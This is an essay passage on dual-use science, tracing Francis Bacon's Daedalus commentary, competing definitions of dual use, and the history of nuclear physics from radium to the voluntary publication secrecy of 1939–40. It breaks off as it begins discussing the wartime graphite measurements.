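# Dual-use science from Francis Bacon to advanced AI: nuclear weapons and climate change as precedents

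## Bacon's remark and the meanings of dual use

Knowledge or technology is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear fission is used in both power stations and bombs. Research on a virus can help doctors prepare for an epidemic, but it could also help someone start one. Governments also use the term in a narrower legal sense, for goods with both civilian and military uses, and base export rules on it. Scientists, companies and states have to decide how to handle discoveries that could do both good and harm.

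Nuclear weapons and climate change are two of the largest cases of dual-use science, and they are very different. The bomb grew out of basic physics and does harm when someone uses it as its designers intended. Climate change comes from the everyday burning of coal, oil and gas by people who mean no harm. Similar questions now arise about advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or exceed skilled people across a wide range of intellectual work. The worry that science can do harm as well as good is much older than these technologies. Francis Bacon wrote it down in 1609, in a short commentary on a Greek myth that also makes several claims about control that people quote far less often.

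### Daedalus and his inventions

Francis Bacon (1561–1626) was a lawyer and statesman who became Lord Chancellor of England. As a philosopher, he argued that people should study nature by experiment and so gain power over it. His *De Sapientia Veterum* (1609) retells thirty-one ancient myths in Latin and explains what he thought each one taught. He grants in the preface that a clever reader can twist a fable to mean almost anything. If the ancients hid these lessons on purpose, he writes, they were wise, and if they did not, they were lucky to have left such good material. His readings can therefore be useful even if no Greek poet intended them.

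The nineteenth chapter of *Of the Wisdom of the Ancients*, in James Spedding's Victorian translation, is titled "Daedalus; or the Mechanic". Daedalus is a craftsman "of the greatest genius but of very bad character". He lives in exile for murdering a fellow pupil who rivalled him, but foreign kings and cities welcome him. He builds fine things for temples and public places, though he owes most of his fame to harmful inventions. For Pasiphae, the wife of King Minos of Crete, he makes a device that lets her mate with a bull, and she gives birth to the Minotaur, a monster that eats young people. He builds the Labyrinth to hide and secure the monster, and Bacon thinks it wicked in purpose but admirable in workmanship. Daedalus then devises a thread for retracing the maze because, Bacon says, he does not want to be known only for harmful works and wants people to come to him for remedies too.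 Minos hunts him persistently but never manages to hold him. Finally, Daedalus teaches his son Icarus to fly, and the boy, a beginner who likes to show off, falls into the sea.

Bacon's commentary follows the order of the story and makes several independent claims. He says first that gifted makers suffer from envy more bitterly than any other class of people, and that it never lets them rest. He then criticizes the judges for banishing Daedalus. Exile ruins most people, he argues, because they can make a living only at home, but a skilled craftsman does as well or better abroad, since people tend to undervalue the makers they grew up with and admire strangers. Banishment therefore barely punished Daedalus, and it gave foreign kings the benefit of his skill.

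Bacon writes that human life owes a great deal to the arts, in religion, in government and in ordinary comfort, but that instruments of lust and of death come "out of the same fountain." He names poisons and guns, and judges that they far exceed the Minotaur in cruelty. The image of a single fountain implies that the same work produces both useful and harmful things, a point the mathematician John von Neumann made again in a 1955 essay on technology.

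The Labyrinth stands for machinery in general. So many parts of an intricate invention resemble one another that nobody can sort them by judgement alone, and only experiment, represented by the thread, leads a person through. The thread is both the method by which people understand a device and the remedy by which they undo one. Bacon then concludes, in the sentence that later writers quote, that just as the man who made the maze also showed people the way out, the mechanical arts serve for both harm and cure, and can largely cancel their own effects.

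The story gives doubtful support to that last part. The thread offers a way out of the Labyrinth, which Daedalus had built himself, but it does nothing to the Minotaur. In the usual telling, the hero Theseus has to kill the monster by hand, after it has eaten many young people. An inventor may well be the person best placed to supply a remedy, but the remedy may come too late or fail to work on the thing people most need to stop.

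In Bacon's reading, Minos stands for the law. Lawmakers condemn harmful contrivances, and often whole arts along with them, but people go on practising the forbidden arts in secret and find shelter everywhere. As evidence he cites the Roman historian Tacitus, who wrote that Rome would always forbid astrologers and always keep them. Astrology is an odd test case for a general rule, because it needs no scarce material or large building, anyone can practise it in private, and its clients want it badly. Bacon does not consider that a ban might hold much better on something that needs a foundry or a rare ore.

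Bacon ends with a more comforting claim, that forbidden arts mostly fail to do what their practitioners promise, so people eventually stop believing in them and the arts fall like Icarus. He thinks their own emptiness exposes them more surely than the law restrains them. This is plausible for astrology and much of alchemy, but poison and gunpowder do what their makers promise. Bacon thinks people get around bans, and for a harmful art that works, he offers only the hope that the same skill will also produce a cure.

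### One Latin sentence in three English versions

Later uses of the sentence depend largely on how it was translated. Bacon wrote that the mechanical arts are *usus ambigui*, "of ambiguous use", and added two clauses. The first English translation appeared in 1619, in his lifetime. Spedding's followed in the 1850s, and another version circulated in popular nineteenth-century editions.

| Version | The two uses | What the arts do to their own effects |
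|---|---|---|
| Latin, 1609 | "et ad nocumentum et ad remedium" | "fere virtus earum seipsam solvit et retexit" |
| First English translation, 1619 | "as well for hurt as for remedy" | "in a manner, power both to loose and bind themselves" |
| Spedding's translation | "as well for the cure as for the hurt" | "for the most part to dissolve their own spell" |
| Popular nineteenth-century version | "as well to produce as to prevent mischief" | "their virtue almost destroys or unwinds itself" |

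The translators agree that the arts serve both harm and cure, though Bacon put the harm first and Spedding put the cure first. They differ on the second clause. Its Latin verbs mean roughly "loosens and unweaves", and Bacon had already used *retexere*, to unweave, for the thread that retraces the maze. In the translation of 1619, the arts can bind as well as loosen, but nothing in the Latin corresponds to "bind", and Bacon's own arts tend to undo themselves. How reassuring the remark is depends on *fere*, "almost" or "for the most part", which each translator weighs differently. Spedding's wording implies that the arts usually repair their own damage, while the wording of the popular version is closer to implying that they almost do.

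The version of Bacon's remark that reached computer science uses the words "hurt" and "remedy". Russell and Norvig (2020) quote it in the opening chapter of *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard university textbook now in its fourth edition, when they discuss the risks and benefits of AI. They use the wording of the 1619 translation rather than either later one, and they stop at "remedy". Students who meet Bacon there learn that technology can both harm and help, which most will already have believed. They do not learn of his half-promise that the arts undo their own harm, or of his low opinion of exile and prohibition.

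### Abuse as an objection to knowledge

Eleven years after the book on myths, Bacon sounded far less worried in *Novum Organum* (1620), the main statement of his method for studying nature. Aphorism 129 of its first book addresses the abuse of knowledge. He expects the objection that people may use the arts and sciences for malevolent or luxurious purposes, and replies that the same could be said of talent, courage, strength, beauty, riches and light. Once mankind recovers its rights over nature, he argues, right reason and true religion will govern how people use the power.

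Bacon argues that every good thing can be abused, and that since nobody rejects strength or light for that reason, nobody should reject knowledge for it either. This is a good argument against someone who wants to give up the study of nature altogether, but a much weaker one against someone who accepts science in general and asks about one particular invention. Strength and courage are also limited by the person who has them. A strong man can hurt a few people before others stop him, while a gun or a poison multiplies what one person can do. Bacon knew this in 1609, when he ranked guns and poisons above the Minotaur. He gives no grounds for the final step of his argument, a prediction about reason and religion.

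In the same aphorism, Bacon writes that political reform seldom comes without violence and confusion, but that inventions bring their benefits "without injuring or afflicting any". A little later he names printing, the compass and gunpowder as the three inventions that have most changed the world.

In *Francis Bacon on the Political Dangers of Scientific Progress*, the political scientist Studer (1998) tries to explain the mismatch between the two books. She notes that the second edition of the book on myths came out only a year before *Novum Organum*, so Bacon is unlikely to have forgotten what he wrote in it. She points instead to his frequent remark that he expected different readers to attend to different levels of his teaching. On her reading, the cheerful passages are rhetoric, and the Daedalus chapter shows that he was never naive about what people would do with their power over nature.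 She adds that he had already rejected as "hopelessly impolitic and improvident" many of the schemes for controlling science that people still propose. In Spedding's translation, Bacon uses the same two adjectives for the banishment of Daedalus, and exile is the measure he criticises most sharply.

Bacon may have stressed the benefits in 1620 simply because he was recruiting helpers. In aphorism 129 he says openly that he needs them and that "the industry of others must be quickened". The two texts also don't flatly contradict each other. The Daedalus chapter discusses poisons and guns, but it never concludes that people should stop inventing. The 1609 and 1620 texts differ in how much Bacon says about the dangers and in whether he thinks anyone can govern them.

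Late in life, Bacon imagined an institution that might govern the use of science. He wrote *New Atlantis*, an unfinished story, at about sixty-three, and it appeared the year after his death. In it, European sailors reach the island of Bensalem, where a college of researchers called Salomon's House studies nature for the public good. The researchers meet to decide which of their inventions to publish and which to hold back. They swear an oath of secrecy and may withhold a discovery even from the state. According to *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, a modern commentary, this arrangement is the book's real novelty, rather than the many machines Bacon foresaw. The commentary describes Salomon's House as a temple in which people gave equal thought to the progress of science and to the laws of its legitimate use.

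Inventors now exercise the control that lawmakers held under the law of Minos, and they exercise it earlier, by withholding news of a device before anyone else can build one. If people evade bans, this secrecy is attractive because they cannot easily smuggle an art they have never heard of. But the public must then trust the sort of person whose character Bacon had questioned in the Daedalus chapter. Studer remarks that Bacon never shows how the fellowship works from day to day, or what envy might follow when the college puts up a statue to one of its inventors.

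Paterson (1989), in *The Secular Control of Scientific Power*, considers what would keep such people honest. In an earlier essay he had argued that Bacon did not regard Christianity as the ultimate guide of applied science, which leaves little role for "true religion". The remaining suggestion is that scientists will take part in political rule. That solves the problem only if being a scientist makes someone a good person, and Paterson finds this belief in deep tension with Bacon's psychology of the scientist. His answer is that scientists who selfishly want fame may behave as if they were humane and charitable, because humane and charitable works bring fame.

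The myth partly supports Paterson, since Daedalus produces the thread out of concern for his reputation. But he had won his greatest fame with the harmful works, he killed a rival out of envy, and his son died showing off. Secrecy is also a problem, because a researcher who agrees to withhold a dangerous discovery gives up the public applause that was supposed to restrain researchers, unless the good opinion of a few colleagues sworn to secrecy is enough.

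### Four contrasts under one name

Bacon used a single phrase for the whole subject. Modern law and research ethics use the term "dual use" for at least four different distinctions, and each classifies the same cases differently.

- Civilian or military use turns on who the user is. The chemical thiodiglycol is a common solvent with occasional uses in cosmetics and microscopy, and it is also an ingredient in making mustard gas. Export controls mostly deal with goods of this kind.
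- Peaceful or non-peaceful use turns on the purpose. Army doctors who vaccinate soldiers are military users with a peaceful purpose, and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, leaves room for protective work of that sort.
- Legitimate or illegitimate use turns on right and authority. A police force may break into a suspect's phone under a court order, and a government may use the same software against its critics.
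- Benevolent or malevolent use turns on intention. One reader of a paper on a virus wants to make a vaccine, and another wants to spread the disease.

People also use the term approvingly, for military research that turns out to have civilian uses. The usual example is packet switching, the internet's underlying method of sending data in small separate blocks. Engineers first developed it so that military bases could communicate after a nuclear attack.

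The ethicist Nicholas Evans, writing in The Conversation in January 2017, objected that people treat such contrasts as interchangeable. A military technology need not be bad, as packet switching shows, and a civilian use need not be good, as in his example of police forces that have adopted equipment and tactics from war. He adds a contrast between offence and defence, which is even harder to apply. Between 1997 and 2000, in a programme called Project Clear Vision, American researchers rebuilt Soviet bomblets for spreading biological weapons. They would have built the same bomblets for offence or defence, so although the government described the work as protection against an attack, critics could see it as a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

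The confusion causes practical problems because each contrast suggests a different remedy. When the contrast is between civil and military use, a government may welcome both and want only to control who gets the goods. It may even cite the dual use to justify funding. When the contrast is between benign and malevolent use, someone has to weigh the research's benefits against the harm a stranger could do with it, and a list of approved countries helps very little. A letter from the University of Pennsylvania, which *Issues in Science and Technology* printed in 2018 in a discussion of the article *The Limits of Dual Use*, describes how the meaning changed. Before 2001, the term mostly referred to the distinction between civil and military technology. The benign-or-malign sense emerged after Australian researchers accidentally made a lethal mousepox virus, and it now dominates life sciences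 policy.

The same letter gives a good example of how much the two senses can differ. A virus that kills everyone it infects would make a poor weapon for an army, which could not control it after release, but that might not deter a doomsday cult. The letter mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and also tried to spread anthrax. An official would therefore rank the virus low for military value but very high for possible malice. Conversely, a psychiatric drug that helps traumatised soldiers has a military use that is plainly beneficial. A second correspondent, from the University of Bradford, thought the old term had been used so long in discussing chemical and biological weapons that replacing it would only cause confusion.

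Formal definitions of dual use also differ, mainly over what has to happen before something counts as harm. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter collect several in *Creative Uses of IT*. The philosopher John Forge calls an item dual use if weapons were not its main purpose but there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will improvise one from it. The World Health Organization speaks of research that has a clear intended benefit but that someone could easily misapply to do harm. Germany's main research funder and its national academy write more loosely of research that can have harmful as well as beneficial effects.

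These definitions classify an improved coal furnace differently. Forge's excludes it because a furnace is not a weapon. The World Health Organization's also excludes it, because an owner who uses it to heat a factory is not misapplying it. The German wording covers research on the furnace, because only the effects count. Whether climate change is a dual-use problem therefore depends on which definition a committee adopts. Riebe and colleagues object that Forge's definition, because it is built around weapons, leaves out technology that does harm in other ways.

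Computing is also hard to fit into these definitions. Riebe and colleagues cite Lin's 2016 argument that information technology is not dual use in the way that physics, chemistry and biology are, because it is general-purpose and does no direct harm. The argument has some merit, since a definition that covers every spreadsheet doesn't help an export office. But American law defines weapons of mass destruction by their poisons, disease organisms or radiation, which leaves out a cyberattack on a power grid or water system, even one that kills many people. Riebe and colleagues treat encryption, spyware and AI as dual-use cases. They report that the Turkish government used FinFisher, a German spyware product, in 2016 and 2017, although the German government had never approved its export. Many people would call this use illegitimate, even though the user was a government and no ordinary weapon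 was involved.

Riebe and colleagues note that the possible harms of basic research are difficult to assess. As a technology matures, its harmful uses become clearer but harder to prevent. Rules imposed early will restrict a lot of harmless work, but if regulators wait for good evidence, the knowledge may already have spread.

### Misuse, accident and by-product harm

A car can hurt people in three ways. A driver can steer it into a crowd on purpose, or skid on ice and hit a cyclist. The exhaust also makes the air along the road a little worse to breathe on every normal trip, even with a careful driver and sound brakes.

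Misuse is harm that someone does on purpose with knowledge or a tool. An accident is harm that nobody intends and that happens because something went wrong, such as a worn part, a slip of the hand or a skipped step. By-product harm comes from the ordinary, well-meant use of a technology, when nobody intends the harm and nothing fails. One can usually tell the three apart by asking whether anyone intended the harm and whether anything failed.

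Arguments about dual use are mainly about misuse and, to a slightly lesser extent, accidents. Evans distinguishes the two in The Conversation and gives an example of a laboratory accident. In 2014, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, were at risk from live anthrax because an incomplete procedure had failed to kill the spores. Nobody meant any harm, so checking the buyer of the anthrax would not have helped, but a safer procedure would have.

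The term "dual use" fits by-product harm least well, because the harm occurs even when nobody misuses the technology and nothing malfunctions. A car dealer can refuse to sell to a customer who talks about driving into crowds, and better brakes and driving lessons can prevent some skids. None of these measures reduces exhaust. Only a different engine or fuel, or less driving, does that, and those changes affect everyone.

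Bacon's examples cover the meanings of dual use unevenly. His poisons and guns are cases of misuse, and Icarus died in an accident. The Minotaur comes closest to by-product harm, since the device did exactly what the person who commissioned it wanted, and the monster was an unintended result. The fit is loose, because Bacon thought the commission was wicked from the start, and he compares the Minotaur with weapons when he draws his lesson.

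The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. A government that bombs an enemy city may call the act defence and reject the word "misuse", though the harm is just as deliberate either way. People can also learn that they are causing by-product harm. A motorist in 1910 had little idea what exhaust did to anyone's lungs, whereas a motorist today knows and drives to work anyway. That knowledge gives today's motorist a reason to change that the earlier one lacked, but the drive is still not misuse, because its only purpose is to get to work.

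## Nuclear physics before the bomb, 1903–1940

Almost all the research that made an atomic bomb conceivable had no military aim. Between the discovery of radioactivity in 1896 and that of fission in December 1938, physicists and chemists mainly wanted to know what atoms are made of. A few of them warned early on that the answer might be dangerous, but for more than thirty years nobody could tell whether they were right.

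### Forecasts from radium

In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. Each gram gives off about 100 calories an hour, and physicists who measured it for several years saw no decline. The Spectator (1909) reported that radium produces as much heat in three and a half days as the same weight of coal does when it burns, and physicists expected it to give out two million times as much in total.

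By 1903, Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy had worked out that radium atoms were breaking up and turning into other elements. Soddy warned that year that the earth was "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. Rutherford joked to a colleague the same year that a wave of disintegration might run through all matter and turn the globe into helium. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects four decades of such remarks and credits Soddy with the first public warning.

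Pierre Curie gave his own warning in his Nobel lecture in Stockholm, *Radioactive substances, especially radium* (Curie, 1905). He describes how a person can carry a little radium salt in a pocket for a few hours and feel nothing, then develop a stubborn sore two weeks later. He then says that radium could become very dangerous "in criminal hands", though he doesn't mention a radium bomb, and asks whether mankind is ready to profit from nature's secrets. He compares radium with Alfred Nobel's explosives, which have allowed people to do wonderful work but have also served the "great criminals" who lead nations into war. Curie sides with Nobel in expecting more good than harm, but like Bacon in 1620, he states this as a belief and doesn't argue for it.

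There was good reason to doubt that anyone could build an atomic bomb. Soddy pointed out that gunpowder explodes because each burning grain sets off its neighbours, whereas a radium atom breaks up without disturbing the atoms around it. Nobody could speed up the decay, either. The chemist William Ramsay remarked in 1911 that radium would make an undreamt-of explosive if it released its energy as fast as guncotton, but added that the supply was tiny.

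H. G. Wells supposed that someone would find a way to release atomic energy. Soddy (1909) had turned six free public lectures in Glasgow into a popular book, *The Interpretation of Radium*. Wells (1914) dedicated his novel *The World Set Free* to that book and acknowledged that long passages came from its eleventh chapter. The novel's "atomic bombs" contain an invented element, Carolinum, and keep erupting for weeks, "absolutely unapproachable and uncontrollable", until they have nearly used up their energy (reprinted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2018). After the bombs have wrecked the great cities, the survivors set up a world government. Wells had read about a substance that releases its energy slowly, so he imagined a slow bomb, whereas a real atomic bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second.

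Rutherford told an American audience in April 1914 that the novel's idea did not look promising. Two years later, during the First World War, he hoped that nobody would succeed until mankind had learned to live in peace. Soddy still thought success more likely than Rutherford did. The Spectator (1920) quoted his view that an almost immediate discovery was unlikely but not impossible.

Some people wanted to stop the research. When a newspaper suggested suppressing results that might lead to the release of atomic energy, the physicist Francis Aston replied in 1922 that our apelike ancestors had doubtless grumbled about cooked food and the dangers of fire. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky, who thought atomic energy inevitable, wrote that year that scientists must hold themselves responsible for the consequences of their discoveries. In 1927 the Bishop of Ripon proposed, half in jest,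 that physicists and chemists take ten years off. Robert Millikan, who led the California Institute of Technology, objected because he was sure that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork".

The best-known exchange of the period took its titles from the myth that Bacon had used. In *Daedalus*, a Cambridge lecture of 1923, the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane took the craftsman as a model for the modern scientist and looked forward to what biology would do to human life. He also expected windmills to replace coal. The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied in 1924 with *Icarus*, in which he feared that whole populations would share the boy's fate. He argued that science gives people more power to get what they already want but does nothing to make rulers kinder, an objection that doesn't depend on atomic weapons or any other particular invention. He thought the best hope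 was for one group, perhaps the United States, to become dominant, since its rule might grow into a world government. In a 1924 defence of chemical weapons, Haldane wrote that only divine intervention could save humanity from weapons that used the forces inside the atom, but he did not expect anyone to master those forces until after people had travelled to the moon.

### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's patent

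In 1932 two results from Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge revived the newspapers' hopes of boundless energy. James Chadwick identified the neutron, a particle about as heavy as a proton but with no electric charge. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two. Rutherford was proud of the work but irritated by the newspaper stories. In September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available was "talking moonshine."

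The arithmetic supported Rutherford. Each lithium nucleus that splits releases about 17 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts from burning a molecule of fuel. But a nucleus is a tiny target whose positive charge repels protons, and only about one proton in 100 million hit one. If each proton carries a million electron volts, the experiment uses about six million times as much energy as it releases. Still, Rutherford was less certain than his famous remark suggests. Around 1930 he had told Maurice Hankey, a senior defence official, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, and in 1936 he said that neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce slow ones using little energy.

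Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, read about the speech in London and was bothered by it. He first took a scheme using protons to Rutherford, who, Szilard told a friend, threw him out of his office. He had a better idea on a walk, though historians dispute the date. If an element absorbed one neutron and gave out two, those two could strike two more nuclei, which would release four. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei would not repel them, and the experimenter would not have to keep supplying projectiles because the reaction would make its own. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934 but made little of it.

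Szilard applied for a British patent in June 1934, completed the specification in April 1935 and asked the Patent Office to keep it secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through the text on his blog, Restricted Data, and found that Szilard claims a chain reaction carried by neutrons or similar particles and describes how to use the heat to drive a turbine, but doesn't know what fuel would work. In his main example, carbon absorbs a double neutron and releases a single one, then beryllium absorbs the single one and releases a double. Nobody had observed a double neutron. Each step also supplies only one projectile for the next, so the reaction would continue without growing. He mentions a beryllium reaction that would grow, but it absorbs energy instead of releasing it. Popular histories often treat the patent as one on the atomic bomb, but it contains no bomb and no fission. An early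 draft named uranium and thorium as possible fuels, but Szilard dropped that claim, and he had expected the atoms to become radioactive, not to split.

Szilard did have explosives in mind. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) quotes his warning to the British government of a small but real possibility of bombs many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. Historians disagree about what he wanted from the patent. Weart thinks he wanted some control over how people used his work. Alex Wellerstein says in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that a secret patent was a way to make military officials look at the idea and perhaps pay for experiments. Grace published her own study of Szilard in 2015 with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary, *New report*, she found his purpose unclear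 and judged that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention.

Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to ignore Szilard in 1934, because his scheme depended on a nuclear process that nobody knew existed. A reader of Wellerstein's blog objected that Rutherford had proposed double neutrons in 1920, so the patent was less eccentric than it now looks. Szilard himself nearly gave up in the last days of 1938, when he wrote to the Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent after his latest candidate element had failed. A month later he cabled, telling it to disregard the letter. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* adds that he was later glad not to have begun his search in Britain, because success there might have given Germany the bomb first.

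### Fission and the arithmetic of a chain reaction

Szilard changed his mind after news from two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and expected to find radium among the products, but in December 1938 they found barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden to escape Nazi persecution, and she worked out an explanation with her nephew, Otto Frisch.

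Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. A neutron that enters it can make the drop wobble and stretch into a dumb-bell. The positive charges at the two ends push each other apart, the neck breaks, and two smaller nuclei fly off at great speed. The pieces weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass becomes energy, about 200 million electron volts for each nucleus that splits, compared with several million in ordinary radioactive decay. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. When Frisch explained the process to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, Bohr said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Frisch named it "fission", the biologists' word for cell division.

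Each fission also releases about 2.5 neutrons on average. Some escape through the surface of the uranium, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. If exactly one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a power station. If fewer do, it dies out, and if more do, it grows. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons because it has less surface relative to its volume. The smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction under given conditions is called the critical mass.

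If two neutrons from every fission each split another nucleus, the number of fissions doubles at each step. Splitting a kilogram of uranium-235, the type of uranium that splits most readily, would take about 80 doublings.

- An amount of 235 grams contains 6.02 × 10²³ nuclei, so a kilogram contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴.
- Eighty-one doublings of a single fission give 2⁸¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is near enough to all of them.
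- At 200 million electron volts each, these fissions release about 8.2 × 10¹³ joules. A tonne of TNT releases about 4.2 × 10⁹ joules, so the kilogram is equivalent to nearly 20,000 tonnes of TNT.

A fast neutron needs roughly a hundred-millionth of a second to reach its next nucleus, so the whole process takes less than a millionth of a second. After 74 doublings, fewer than one nucleus in a hundred has split, and the last seven doublings release almost all the energy. By then the metal is flying apart from its own heat, which stops the reaction, so the chain reaction in a bomb has to be fast. A bomb also needs much more than a kilogram of uranium-235, because a kilogram is well below the critical mass. The calculation gives the energy released if one kilogram within a larger piece splits.

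Uranium from the ground is hard to use in this way. Only 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. One solution is to separate the two, but this is difficult because they are chemically identical. Another is to slow the neutrons down with a material called a moderator, because uranium-235 captures slow neutrons much more readily. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself, and the main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen. Slowing the neutrons works for a reactor but not for a bomb, because a chain reaction with slow neutrons is too slow. In April 1939 Bohr thought a bomb was out of reach because separating enough uranium-235 would "take the entire efforts of a country".

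### The attempt at silence in 1939

In 1935, when there was still little to keep secret, Szilard had suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that researchers in the dangerous area share their results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected most people to find this premature "until it will be too late to take any action." British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the schemes he had at the time. They also suspected that he took out patents to make money.

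News of fission reached New York in January 1939. John Dunning's group at Columbia University confirmed the discovery and agreed to keep quiet about it, as Dunning wrote in his notebook on 27 January. But Bohr and Fermi had announced it at a conference in Washington on 26 January, and newspapers reported it within two days. Physicists could still keep secret whether fission releases neutrons, and how many.

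Szilard raised the possibility of a chain reaction with Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia from Fascist Italy. "Nuts!" said Fermi. Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions. They disagreed partly about how likely a chain reaction was and partly about which mistake would be worse.

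On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might need to withhold results, and that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own uranium work and didn't mention secrecy. When no cable had come after several weeks, Joliot-Curie's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

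The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to withhold them. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French note reached New York, he thought there was no secret left. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. If the Americans stayed silent, he argued, Joliot-Curie would have to do the same, because they could read his results without sharing their own.

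On 31 March Szilard and Victor Weisskopf cabled a definite plan to the French team. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Patrick Blackett and Cockcroft supported the plan in Britain. A rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to it.

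Bohr joined with reservations. According to Ord, he believed that science had to be completely open and rise above national disputes for the world to progress. Weart writes that he also did not expect fission to produce a devastating explosion, and thought it difficult or impossible to hide important results from military experts. Still, he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing, though he apparently did not post it at once.

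The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. The report was misleading, because the Washington physicists had seen only a few delayed neutrons, which matter much less. Szilard cabled back to say so, but Joliot-Curie answered the same day that he wanted to publish. Weart found several other motives. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and his team needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact when the only people urging it were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), mentions only one apparent reason for the refusal, a letter in the *Physical Review* that was sent before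 everyone had joined the agreement.

Columbia then released its papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high and made a chain reaction look more feasible than it was. The Columbia group had estimated about two, which suggested that a chain reaction was barely possible.

Governments took notice within days. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. The physicist Georg Joos had approached the education ministry, which held a conference on 29 April. Participants decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. In Britain, George Thomson alerted officials, and by 26 April a minister was asking colleagues to buy up Belgian uranium. Soviet physicists wrote to their Academy of Sciences around the same time.

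### Papers withheld in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in neutral America mostly carried on. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to arrange secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists, whose careers would suffer if they didn't publish. In April 1940 an admiral told him that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished.

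By then Szilard had withheld his own paper, which showed that a reactor would probably work. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had meanwhile measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found it very low. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper. He agreed only when George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him.

In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238, after absorbing a neutron, would turn into a new element that ought to split as easily as uranium-235. That element, plutonium, can fuel a bomb, and because it differs chemically from uranium, it is much easier to separate than uranium-235. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay the paper. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They hadn't seen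 the connection with fission.

Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already writing, on his own initiative, to ask journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. He promised authors that their work would eventually be published with its original date. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Within weeks the committee controlled everything Americans published on fission, though Smyth stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary. Its organizers expected it to be temporary. As Wellerstein told Grace, it gradually turned into civilian and then military secrecy, much of which never ended.

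### What the secrecy achieved

Weart, Ord and Grace's report for MIRI agree that the paper from Paris ended the first attempt at secrecy and helped to start government projects, and that Szilard later kept important results out of print. They differ on how much this later secrecy mattered. Weart argues that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project on average, but that this may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. Ord notes that rivals overlooked several published discoveries.

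Weart writes that the 1939 plan came "within an inch of success", which seems too generous. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission, and *Science News Letter* mentioned explosives on 11 February. In June the German physicist Siegfried Flügge published a calculation of how violently uranium might explode. French silence might have delayed the German project by some months. It might also have delayed the British project, and British work, including a secret 1940 memorandum by Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, later revived the American effort.

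Graphite is the main example used to argue for secrecy. In the usual story, the German physicist Walther Bothe mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption in January 1941, so Germany gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which was always in short supply. On this account, the Germans would have caught the mistake if Fermi had published his own figure. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes it, drawing on the wartime reports. The figures below are in millibarns, a unit of how readily a nucleus absorbs a neutron.

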